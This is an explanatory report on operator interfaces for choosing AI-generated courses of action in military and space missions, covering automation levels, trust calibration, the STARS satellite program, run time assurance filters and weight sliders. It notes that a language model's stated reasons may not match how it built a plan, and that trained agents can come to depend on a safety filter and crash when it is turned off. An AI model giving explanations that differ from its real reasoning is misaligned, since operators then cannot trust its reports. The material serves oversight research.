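# Interfaces for Choosing Among Machine-Generated Courses of Action in Military and Space Operations

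## What does an operator do with a machine-generated course of action?

A course of action (COA) is a complete candidate plan for a mission or task, specific enough that someone can compare it with others and order it carried out. Military staffs have long worked out COAs by hand, and software planners now do some of this work. A planner takes in goals and a situation and returns one or more COAs. The operator, who supervises the planner, then chooses one, changes one or rejects them all. Some planners run on rules and formulas that engineers wrote, while learned planners get their behaviour from training.

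*A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) gives a small naval example. An unknown aircraft enters the airspace around an aircraft carrier, and someone has to decide which friendly aircraft to send to meet it. The candidates are an E-2 (a radar surveillance aircraft) on one patrol station, an interceptor on another, and a relief interceptor from the carrier. Each aircraft, with its route, is a course of action (COA). The choice depends on more than distance. Escorting the intruder takes a different amount of fuel from flying out to identify it by eye. The most direct route may cross restricted airspace, and a detour takes more time or fuel. If the operator holds an interceptor back for 15 minutes, someone has to work out how much fuel it will have left on arrival.

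Suppose one satellite must photograph another to look for damage. It could drift around the target in a wide loop, which uses little propellant but gives distant pictures. It could move in close, which would show more and take less time but leave less room to recover if a thruster sticks. Or it could wait until sunlight reaches the damaged side. The US Air Force's STARS satellite program has worked on problems like this.

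### The five steps

Between the goal and the finished mission, the operator's work falls into five steps. With the intruder they go like this:

1. State preferences. The operator sets what matters, for instance a quick arrival, a reserve of fuel and no flight through restricted airspace.
2. Generate options. The planner works out which aircraft could reach the intruder and by what routes.
3. Compare them. The operator looks at the candidates side by side, on a map, in a table or both.
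4. Choose or change one. The operator orders a COA as it stands, edits the route, asks for more options or refuses them all.
5. Monitor execution. The operator watches the interception and steps in if it goes wrong.

St. John and colleagues hoped for several gains from giving software the second step and part of the third. People under time pressure tend to fix on one or two options, whereas software can show more options, work each out in full and flag problems that a hurried person would miss. The operator can also write the options and have the software look for faults in them.

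The steps need not happen in order. If the first set of options shows that no interceptor can arrive within ten minutes without crossing restricted airspace, the operator has to go back and decide whether to accept a later arrival or cross the airspace. The fifth step is often harder than it sounds. St. John and colleagues point out that watching automation is tedious while it works, and that when it fails the operator must notice the failure, rebuild a picture of the situation and make the decision alone, all at once.

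Army staffs follow much the same sequence without an automated planner. In The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial reprint of US Army doctrine, leaders analyse a mission, develop, analyse and compare alternative COAs, select the best and produce an order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis and COA decision, where COA analysis means wargaming, simulation and risk assessment. The US Marines also test each COA. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, COAs must, for example, differ from each other and address all the tasks. If a planner offered five slight variations on one route, they would fail the test of difference even if the route were good.

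A planner therefore does work that staff officers do, while the commander (the officer in charge) or another operator still makes the decision. It can also share a weakness of staff work. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues. With a planner, the first error can occur when the operator states preferences. If those are wrong, the software may return several plans that fit the stated preferences very well but don't suit the intended mission.

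### How much the operator leaves to the software

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, classify systems by the human's place in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. Hobbs and Li think this suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors its status and gives guidance. This suits cases where people may be too slow or don't need to approve every decision. A human out of the loop gives at most some initial guidance, which may be the only option when a spacecraft cannot communicate regularly with the ground.

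In a single mission, an operator can be in the loop while choosing how a satellite will fly and on the loop while it flies. Having more spacecraft to manage pushes operators towards working on the loop. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) argues that space operations can no longer staff a control room for each spacecraft, so a few operators will have to manage many.

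A finer scale of automation goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea further. Applied to the intruder, the main levels look like this:

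| What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Works out the interception by hand |
| Offers all alternatives | Picks from every aircraft that could reach the intruder |
| Narrows them to a few | Picks from a shortlist |
| Recommends one | Takes the recommendation or finds something else |
| Acts once the operator approves | Answers yes or no to the launch order |
| Acts unless stopped | Has a short time, say thirty seconds, to cancel the order |
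| Acts, then reports | Learns that the interceptor has left |

With each row down the table, the operator does less work and has one fewer chance to catch a bad plan. The biggest change is from "acts once the operator approves" to "acts unless stopped", which is roughly the change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. If the operator is distracted, the interceptor stays on the deck under the approval rule but launches under the veto rule.

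Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four kinds of work that a system can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can rank high on the scale for one and low for another. The interception aid, for example, gathers and analyses data with little human help but leaves the selection to a person. How closely a person should supervise the software depends on how reliable it is and how bad a failure would be, and closer supervision takes more time and attention.

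The scale describes a design and may be a poor guide to what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence for such models, including his point that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Three kinds of planner

A planner built on search or optimisation scores many candidates with an objective function, usually a weighted sum of measures such as time, fuel and risk, and keeps the best. Suppose it must choose between two interceptors using invented penalty points, where fewer is better. The aircraft on patrol gets 2 points for time and 8 for fuel, since it has been flying for hours. The one on the carrier gets 6 for time and 3 for fuel. If time has a weight of 0.7 and fuel 0.3, the aircraft on patrol wins by 3.8 to 5.1. If the weights are swapped, the carrier's aircraft wins by 3.9 to 6.2. The display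 can therefore explain the ranking exactly by showing the factors, weights and scores. It cannot account for factors the formula leaves out, such as the pilot's experience, an example from St. John and colleagues. A formula that engineers wrote for one theatre of operations may also mislead in another. In a large problem, the search may stop before it has covered everything, so the plan it ranks first is only the best it found. Rule-based planners, which apply doctrine and expert knowledge as explicit rules, can also be explained, and Park and colleagues rate them highly for interpretability.

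A reinforcement-learning planner learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries actions, receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts itself to maximize its reward. Training produces a policy, a function that maps the current state (such as a satellite's position and velocity) to the next action (such as a burst of thrust). Because a policy gives one action at a time, someone has to run it forward in simulation to get a whole COA. The operator can then see the predicted path with its fuel and time, and can find out what the designers rewarded. It is much harder to explain why the path bends where it does. The policy is typically a neural network, and Hobbs and Li note that although engineers can read its weights and connections, these interact in such complex ways that the network is in effect a black box to its user. The policy also does not ordinarily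 contain a list of rejected plans that the operator could inspect.

Engineers can add a run time assurance (RTA) filter behind such a policy to check each command and change any that would break a safety limit. Hobbs and Li consider RTA the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Because engineers fully understand how the filter works, a display can show which limit caused a change. The operator still has to judge whether the rest of the plan is good.

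A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a written description of the situation and the orders, it writes a COA. Park and colleagues report that such models have shown potential for generating COAs rapidly. An operator can also ask the model why it chose a plan and get an answer in ordinary sentences, which neither a policy nor a table of scores can provide. But the model generates both the plan and the explanation by predicting likely text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that shaped the plan. It can even write about protecting the flank when its plan leaves the flank open. The operator can check the plan against the map, but cannot tell from the screen whether the explanation matches the computation that produced the plan.

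Designers can combine these kinds. Park and colleagues propose an architecture that uses rules, end-to-end learning and other AI methods together. They concede that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature existing military systems are.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that Hobbs and her co-authors build on, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with a planner means accepting, changing or refusing its proposal. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do, and one can be high while the other is low. An operator may trust a planner but have no time to start it up. Hobbs and colleagues note that an overloaded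 operator is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and the planner's actual reliability in the case at hand. A fair score has to count good and bad plans separately, because an operator can accept the right number of plans but choose the wrong ones. For example, if 90 of a planner's 100 plans are good, an operator who accepts 90 could be accepting all 10 bad plans and rejecting 10 good ones. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for a related quality, how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator who trusts a planner that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution.

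Overtrust means trusting a system to do more than it can. In an example from St. John and colleagues, a car's following-distance alarm may not account for fresh oil on the road, which lengthens the stopping distance. A driver who keeps the usual gap because the alarm is silent trusts it too much. Lee and See describe a case with much larger consequences, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

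Operators can also trust automation too little (undertrust). *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes drivers who distrust their car's automation and keep driving manually, even though the automation could drive more safely and efficiently. Lee and See report that some paper-mill operators likewise rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deference to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. For example, an operator might order the top-ranked interception even though the map plainly shows its route crossing restricted airspace. Overtrust often causes this behaviour, but fatigue or a heavy workload may also produce it.

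The right amount of trust in a planner will rarely be fixed. St. John and colleagues observed that most laboratory studies treated automation failure as a missed signal, a false alarm or a sudden breakdown. They argued that much automation fails only partly, and in foreseeable conditions, such as when a data link is down or the fleet has an aircraft newer than the formula. They wanted operators to adjust their trust to the quality of the data and the algorithm, and to their own state. A tired and overloaded operator may be right to rely on an imperfect planner, because the operator's own judgement is worse than usual.

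Real operators may not adjust so smoothly. According to Hobbs and Li, people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect and quickly lose trust after any mistake. They cite a pilot who thought that a single error by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. An experiment on students may therefore be a poor guide to how readily serving operators would accept a planner's COA.

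## How does a reinforcement-learning planner produce several courses of action?

Since a policy gives only one command at a time, software has to run it forward in a simulator to produce a COA. The software applies the first command, computes where the satellite would be a second later, gives that state to the policy and repeats the cycle until the task ends. These positions form the predicted trajectory, and adding up the fuel for each burn gives the total the COA would use. To offer three COAs, the planner can run three different policies from the same starting point.

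The Air Force Research Laboratory built a prototype of this kind in its three-year STARS program. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts: neural networks that fly several satellites, a safety filter on their output, an interface for the operator, and a laboratory for testing all three together. The team worked on a hypothetical mission, in simulation and with drones standing in for satellites.

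### From a task to a set of agents

The main task in STARS is inspection. One satellite, the deputy, flies around another, the chief, and tries to see every point on its surface. A point counts as inspected when the deputy has a clear line of sight to it and the Sun is shining on it. Some elliptical paths around the chief need no fuel, so a fuel-efficient inspection can consist of a few small burns with long drifts between them. The training results reflected this. Agents (the program's word for trained policies) did best on inspection when they chose from a set of fixed thrust levels, whereas docking, which needs constant fine corrections, suited agents that could pick any thrust within a range.

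What an agent learns depends on the reward its designers choose. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete reward for a docking task. The agent earned 1 point for docking at a safe speed and lost 1 point for crashing, for straying more than 200 metres away or for using too much time or thrust. It also earned 0.0125 points for each metre it moved closer. Designers can also subtract points for every burn to train an agent that uses less fuel, or for every second to train a faster one. Over many simulated runs, the two agents would learn to fly differently.

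STARS began with agents that controlled only where the deputy went, then added control over where it pointed, and then trained teams of deputies. In one version, one policy chose the next waypoint and another flew the deputy to it. With three inspectors and 20 inspection points, a collision was practically certain if two waypoints lay less than 250 metres apart and another satellite was likely to cross between them. Reward alone had not taught the agents to avoid these collisions.

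### What the operator sees and chooses

A trained network is typically deterministic, so the same input always gives the same command (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, 2026). Running one agent twice from the same start in the same simulator would therefore produce the same course of action both times.

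STARS uses several agents, which the team trained with different priorities or from different starting states. The operator enters a preference, such as time or fuel efficiency, and the interface shows several predicted trajectories, each from a different agent. The operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan. For the satellite with suspected damage, one agent's trajectory might cover the damaged side in an hour, while another's might take three hours and use a third of the propellant.

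The operator can't ask for something halfway between the two unless someone trained an agent for it before the mission. The team had hoped to let operators reweight the goals during flight, using policies that accept new weights after training, but judged the method too immature for the interface. Once an agent is flying, the operator has few ways to direct its individual actions. Two agents trained with different rewards may still fly almost the same path, which is why some planners search for distinct alternatives.

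The operator compares lines on a screen, but choosing one puts an agent in control of the satellite. The line is only a forecast of how the agent will behave, because the agent keeps reacting to the satellite's actual position. If a thruster underperforms, the agent may be able to correct for it, whereas a fixed list of burns would not. After choosing, the operator supervises on the loop and can override the agent with scripted commands.

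These forecasts should be quick to make. The STARS networks and most versions of the safety filter took well under 2 milliseconds per decision on the kind of processors spacecraft carry, so a thousand decisions would take less than two seconds, not counting the simulator's running time.

### The run time assurance filter

Ideally, engineers would prove that a network is safe before flying it. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that one network for two-dimensional docking would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region and would never crash. So far, such proofs work only for networks that have few inputs and outputs and control simple motion, so STARS puts an RTA filter between the agent and the thrusters.

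Hobbs and colleagues list eleven kinds of limit for the filter to enforce in STARS. The deputy must not, for example, hit another satellite, approach too fast, wander too far, point a sensitive sensor at the Sun, overheat, drain its battery or exceed its fuel allowance. If it loses power and its thrusters stop working, it must also be able to drift for an extended period without hitting the chief.

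Engineers write each limit as a function $h_i(x)$ of the satellite's state $x$. The function is zero or positive when the satellite is within the limit. The safe set, $C_S$, contains the states that satisfy every limit. The agent's desired command is $u_{\text{des}}$, and the actual command that reaches the thrusters is $u_{\text{act}}$. The filter comes in two main forms.

A switching filter predicts the next state under the agent's command, written $\phi(x, u_{\text{des}})$ here. If that state is safe, the command goes through. Otherwise a backup controller takes over with its own command, $u_b$:

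$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An optimisation filter looks for the smallest change to the agent's command that satisfies a barrier constraint for every limit:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

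Here $h_i$ is the remaining margin, $\dot{h}_i$ is the rate at which it changes, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the margin may shrink. When the margin is zero, $\alpha$ is also zero, so the margin can't shrink further.

Both forms need a carefully defined safe set, because a satellite can obey every limit now and still be moving too fast to stop in time. Hamilton and colleagues therefore use a stricter set, in which the satellite always has a safe command available.

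Their docking task had a speed limit that works well as an example in one dimension. Rounded slightly, it allows 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002 for each metre of distance from the chief. Suppose the deputy is 100 metres out and closing at 0.39 metres per second. The limit there is 0.40, so the margin is

$$h = 0.2 + 0.002 \times 100 - 0.39 = 0.01$$

The agent now commands an acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared towards the chief. After one second the deputy would be closing at 0.44 metres per second, which breaks the limit.

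With a switching filter, the backup controller brakes. If it brakes at 0.08, the deputy slows to 0.31 metres per second, which is safe but about a fifth slower than before.

With an optimisation filter, suppose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, which lets the deputy use up margin at a rate of half what remains per second. The margin shrinks as the deputy speeds up and as it gets closer, so $\dot{h} = -u - 0.002 \times 0.39$, where $u$ is the acceleration. The constraint becomes

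$$-u - 0.00078 + 0.005 \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad u \le 0.0042$$

The permitted value closest to the agent's 0.05 is 0.0042, and the deputy speeds up slightly, to 0.394. It stays under the limit and keeps approaching.

An optimisation filter can also handle many limits at once, while a switching filter usually handles one or a few and tends to intervene earlier than necessary. STARS uses optimisation for most limits and switching for those that don't fit the barrier formula, such as total fuel.

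Aircraft have long used run time assurance, though without machine learning. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system leaves a human pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. According to Hobbs and Li, it entered the fleet in 2014 and has since saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, and it acts only after a human pilot would have acted. A pilot can understand that manoeuvre at once. The change is far less noticeable when an optimisation filter reduces an acceleration from 0.05 to 0.0042, so the operator needs a display that shows it.

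### Setting limits and watching interventions

The STARS interface has a panel for the filter, with each limit on its own tile. The operator can type in values, switch limits on or off, and rank them by dragging the tiles or entering numbers. An information icon opens a help card that explains how the filter enforces that limit and uses a picture to show what each number means. Another menu shows the limit in context. For battery power, the operator can type the minimum charge or drag a marker on a drawing.

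The ranking matters when the satellite can't stay within every limit at once. For example, the antenna may have to point at a ground station that lies in almost the same direction as the Sun, while a sensor on the same face must avoid the Sun. The operator has to say in advance whether ground contact or protecting the sensor comes first.

A separate timeline shows when and why the filter intervened. In the team's mock-up, the filter intervened to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. If the timeline showed many interventions of one kind, the operator might suspect that the chosen agent was a poor match for the current limits and try another.

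Hobbs and colleagues found many more ways to give operators control over the filter than over the agents. They connected the interface to their drone laboratory, where the operator could change agents and limits and the controllers responded in real time. This makes the interface powerful but risky, because a change made halfway through a mission can put the forecast behind the original choice out of date.

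### Why the satellite may leave the displayed path

The filter is one cause of inaccurate forecasts. In the docking example, a forecast made without it might show the deputy closing from 100 metres to 20 in about three minutes, at a steady 0.44 metres per second. With the speed limit in force, the same stretch takes at least four and a quarter minutes. An operator who chose that COA for its speed would have relied on a wrong estimate. Designers can avoid this by including the filter in the simulation, but the system would then have to recompute the forecast whenever the operator changed a limit.

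Some agents also come to depend on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, some with various filters and some without, to balance a pendulum or dock a satellite in two or three dimensions. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. An agent that has learned to fly safely should do about equally well both ways. The results below are for docking agents that trained with one type of switching filter and one common training algorithm. Half lost a small amount of reward whenever the filter intervened.

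| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty, the agents in two dimensions relied on the filter for much of their safe flying. The penalty eliminated this dependence in three dimensions but only reduced it in two. Agents trained on the pendulum showed no dependence. Even among agents trained with the same setup, some became dependent and others didn't, depending on the random seed. The experiments support the claim that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence and that a penalty makes it less likely. The STARS paper's summary of this work is stronger, stating that agents will become dependent unless the reward discourages it. The best agents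 in the study were trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits.

The panel lets the operator switch limits off, which can be dangerous if the agent has learned to depend on them. For example, an agent may have learned to approach fast and let the filter slow it down. Its forecast looks fine while the speed limit is on, but if the operator switches the limit off to save time, the agent may crash, even though it docked reliably in every run the operator saw.

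A real system can also behave differently from its simulator. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues reported a flight test, on a small satellite in low Earth orbit, of an agent that grew out of STARS research. The agent chose pointing directions and had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before launch, the team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulator, then ten with the flight processor connected to a better simulator and eight that also included the attitude-control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands. They also showed that the satellite needed more time to settle between commands than the agent allowed.

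In orbit, the satellite's attitude was usually within 5 degrees of what the simulators predicted. The largest differences came while it was settling after big turns. However, the team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. They say exact prediction beforehand is nearly impossible because nobody can know the starting state precisely enough days or weeks ahead. An operator choosing among COAs has only such advance predictions, so showing a band of possible paths would be more honest than showing a single line.

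The satellite may also enter a state that the agent rarely or never met in training. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (Breitfeld, Candela and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a countable number of states. Its planner decided when a satellite should use battery power to take a measurement. The battery level and the cloud types visible to the sensors defined 6,464 possible states. With ordinary trial and error, the planner visited too few of them and failed to beat an existing rule-based method. After practising on every image at every battery level, it beat that method by 13.7% on average. A STARS agent cannot practise on every possible state, because positions and velocities vary continuously.

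A monitor can warn the operator that this may be happening. The 2026 flight team fitted a statistical model, a "watchdog", that predicts an agent's performance from the activity inside its network. During the flight the Sun moved close to the target direction, and the agent turned the sensor away to protect it. After about 1,250 seconds the agent no longer met the pointing requirement. When the team ran the watchdog on the flight data, its predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier. That warning would give an operator time to choose another COA. This is only one event, though, and because the watchdog rated the situation as familiar throughout, the flight didn't test whether it can recognise an unfamiliar one.

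### Operators and the path to fielding

The STARS paper reports no test of whether operators choose well with this interface. The team drew on advice from US Space Force members and research into trust to develop it, but left operator studies, including a planned one with experienced spacecraft operators, to future work. A search in October 2026 found no published results from that study or from any other operator test of STARS. The 2026 flight paper recommends testing interfaces with people early in development, but gives no results from such tests.

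The closest experiments used other systems. *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (Buchner, 2025) compared displays for people supervising simulated spacecraft. Participants performed better with three-dimensional views than with traditional displays, but showing those views in virtual reality did not improve performance further during operations. The benefit of three-dimensional views is mildly encouraging for an interface that draws trajectories. In a flight simulator, Coogan and Feigh examined how 27 participants worked with an AI pilot whose capabilities included a barrier-function filter like the one in STARS. The participants acted as non-pilot operators aboard an aircraft, so the results are more relevant to working alongside a filtered agent than to choosing among its plans.

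A group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office set out what such a system would have to show before it is ready for use. The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness levels, which Hobbs and colleagues published in 2022, score a system from 1 to 9 on two separate scales. The technical scale runs from an idea without code to success on several real missions. On the trust scale, the system's performance must be acceptable and understandable to a widening circle of people:

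| Trust level | Who must accept and understand the system's performance |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, eventually under varied conditions that could cause errors |
| 5 | An operator, in simulation |
| 6–7 | An operator, in a relevant and then an operational environment |
| 8 | An operator, under varied conditions known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, under such conditions |

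Scoring trust and technical readiness separately shows when the two don't match. A system with high trust and low technical readiness can make operators overconfident, and one with the opposite scores may go unused. STARS looks further along in technical readiness than in trust. Its drone tests resemble the real-time testing on stand-ins, such as quadcopters, that technical level 5 requires. It can't reach trust level 5 until operators have used it in simulation and found it acceptable, and the STARS team says that placing the system needs more research. Trust level 9 may be out of reach for almost any system because it requires universal acceptance.

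Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical company that trains a docking agent to offer operators courses of action. At level 3, operators say which settings they would like to adjust. They watch demonstrations at level 4 and work with a prototype at level 5. To make testing in orbit less risky, Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying two real satellites 50 kilometres apart while their software receives positions that put them 1 kilometre apart. A bad manoeuvre would then show up in the data without causing a collision.

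*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) suggests starting more cheaply by giving an agent old telemetry from a similar satellite and letting operators judge its responses. It also describes a proposed mission, DORRE, in which onboard agents and human teams would respond to the same events and be scored on cost, timeliness, quality and risk. The human teams would be students, so even if the agents clearly won, the results would not show how they compare with experienced operators.

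## How do operators state preferences as weights and limits?

A STARS operator picks among agents whose priorities the designers fixed during training. Other planners let the operator set the priorities by weighting measures such as time and fuel or by putting limits on them. A weight sets how much of one measure the planner may give up to improve another, while a limit rules out every plan that crosses it. A planner with a high weight on fuel may still burn a lot of it if that saves enough time, but a planner with a fuel limit of 5 units can't burn 5.1 even to halve the length of the mission.

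### A weighted choice among three paths

Suppose a planner is comparing three paths for inspecting a damaged satellite. It can't add minutes to units of fuel, so it rescales time and fuel use separately, setting the lowest value among the three paths to 0 and the highest to 1.

| Path | Time | Fuel | Scaled time | Scaled fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 min | 6 units | 0 | 1 |
| B | 70 min | 3.6 units | 0.5 | 0.4 |
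| C | 100 min | 2 units | 1 | 0 |

Let $w$ be the weight on time, which leaves $1-w$ for fuel. The objective function is

$$J = w \times \text{scaled time} + (1-w) \times \text{scaled fuel}$$

and the planner picks the path with the lowest $J$. For the three paths this gives

$$J_A = 1 - w, \qquad J_B = 0.4 + 0.1w, \qquad J_C = w$$

C ranks first when $w$ is below about 0.44, and A ranks first when $w$ is above about 0.55. B ranks first only in the narrow range between them.

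All three paths are reasonable choices because each is better than the others on some measure. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The operator has no reason to choose a dominated option, as long as the measures cover everything that matters. The three paths form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates.

If B's fuel rises to 4.4 units, its scaled fuel becomes 0.6 and its cost becomes $0.6 - 0.1w$. B now beats A only if $w$ is below 0.44, and beats C only if $w$ is above 0.55, so no value of $w$ makes B the best option. Yet no other option dominates B, because it is still half an hour faster than C and uses 1.6 units less fuel than A. Many operators might want that compromise.

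A graph of time against fuel shows why. A straight line from A to C passes through 4 units of fuel at 70 minutes, and a weighted sum can pick B only if B lies on or below that line. The same limit applies with any number of measures. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that linear weights cannot select options from the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where it bulges toward worse outcomes, or enforce a strict order of priority. An agent trained on a weighted reward has the same limitation, so a set of such agents may never offer the operator a path like B.

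The operator can get path B by setting a limit. If they ask for the fastest path that uses no more than 5 units, the planner drops A and returns B.

### Problems with a weight slider

With B's fuel back at 3.6 and $w$ at 0.5, B has the lowest cost, 0.45, against 0.5 for both A and C. Suppose the planner then finds a fourth path, D, which takes 160 minutes and uses 2 units of fuel. D is worse than C, which uses the same fuel and finishes an hour sooner. But adding D extends the time scale, which now runs from 40 to 160 minutes. B's scaled time falls to 0.25 and C's to 0.5, so their costs fall to 0.325 and 0.25. The planner now recommends C, although the operator hasn't moved the slider and nothing about B or C has changed.

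The meaning of the 0.5 weight depended on which paths were being compared. With three paths, it made the full time range of 60 minutes equal to the full fuel range of 4 units, or 15 minutes per unit. Going from B to C saves 1.6 units of fuel but adds 30 minutes, which is more than the 24 minutes that the saving justifies at that rate. Adding D doubled the rate to 30 minutes per unit, so the same saving justified 48 minutes and C became preferable to B.

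The planner could remove dominated paths before scaling, which would eliminate D but not a path that takes 160 minutes and uses 1.9 units of fuel. No other path dominates that one, and it also shifts the choice to C. A better design would fix the scales before the mission or label the control with the exchange rate, such as "one unit of fuel is worth 15 minutes". An operator can dispute that rate more easily than a weight of 0.5.

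Sliders also respond unevenly. In the original example, moving the slider from 0 to 0.44 changes nothing, but the next tenth of its travel changes the recommendation from C to B and then to A. An operator who sets it to 0.6, meaning to favour time slightly, gets the path that burns the most fuel. The interface could mark the points where the recommendation changes. It could also show the whole Pareto front, for instance on a parallel coordinates plot, including the options that no slider position would produce.

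### Problems with limits

A planner rejects any option that exceeds a limit, however slightly. If the operator allows 3.5 units, the planner excludes B for exceeding the limit by 0.1, and the mission takes another 30 minutes. The operator might well have allowed the extra 0.1, but the planner had no information to indicate this. Showing near misses and the reasons for their exclusion would help.

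Several limits together may also rule out every plan. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reviews earlier work by Howe and colleagues, who faced this problem with a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. When no plan could satisfy every constraint, the scheduler still recommended plans, and the user chose the best one and then repaired it. Howe and colleagues doubted that a formula written in advance could capture everything a person wants, partly because people's evaluations are probably not linear. For example, an operator may care much more about the last unit of fuel than the first.

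Some planners only add up rewards, so their designers imitate a limit with a huge penalty. Eddy and Kochenderfer (2020) did this in *Markov Decision Processes For Multi-Objective Satellite Task Planning*, for a planner that schedules a satellite's images, ground contacts and battery charging. The planner loses 10,000 points if the battery drops to its minimum or the data storage fills. A ground contact earns 0.1 points per unit of time. If the unit is a second, a ten-minute contact earns 60 points, and it would take 167 of them to outweigh one breach. The penalty therefore works as a limit as long as no plan can earn enough to outweigh it. An operator given a slider for this penalty could, without noticing, set it low enough that the planner would accept a breach in exchange for other rewards.

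A limit, such as those on the STARS run time assurance panel, is safer than a weight for anything that must not happen. Weights suit measures that the operator is willing to trade off against one another.

### When operators can change the weights

Clare and colleagues tested the effects of letting people change a planner's objective function mid-mission. In their simulator, OPS-USERS, one person supervised four uncrewed vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles had to find ten moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

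The planner was an optimisation algorithm with no machine learning. Each vehicle bid for the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder took each task. Bidding continued until no two vehicles had the same task. The operator identified targets, approved every weapon launch and could add areas to search, but could not assign a task to a particular vehicle.

When the planner found a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed green and an alert sounded. The button opened a screen that compared the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy. The operator could drag an unassigned task into the working copy to see whether the vehicles had room for it and which tasks they would drop. The operator then accepted, changed or rejected the schedule.

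The team built three versions of this screen:

- **Fixed.** The planner used the designers' formula, which favoured assigning many high-priority tasks and reaching them quickly. The operator could not change it.
- **Radio buttons.** The operator picked one of five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel.
- **Checkboxes.** The operator picked any combination of the same five.

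A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected goal had a weight of 0.05. If destroying hostile targets was unselected, its weight was 0, so that the planner wouldn't plan an attack without permission. Clare and colleagues deliberately left out finer settings because people who start from a number on a screen tend to adjust it too little.

Thirty students and researchers took part, with an average age of 21, and only one had served in the military. That is a little less worrying because an earlier OPS-USERS experiment had found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience. Ten people used each version. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one with new rules every five minutes. The mission with changing rules began with a wide search and a ban on destroying anything, and ended with an order to destroy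 every hostile target.

#### Performance and rule-breaking

The versions didn't differ significantly on any measure of overall performance: area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Radio buttons did help when there was a single clear goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority, radio-button users found more targets than either of the other groups. But three radio-button users destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did.

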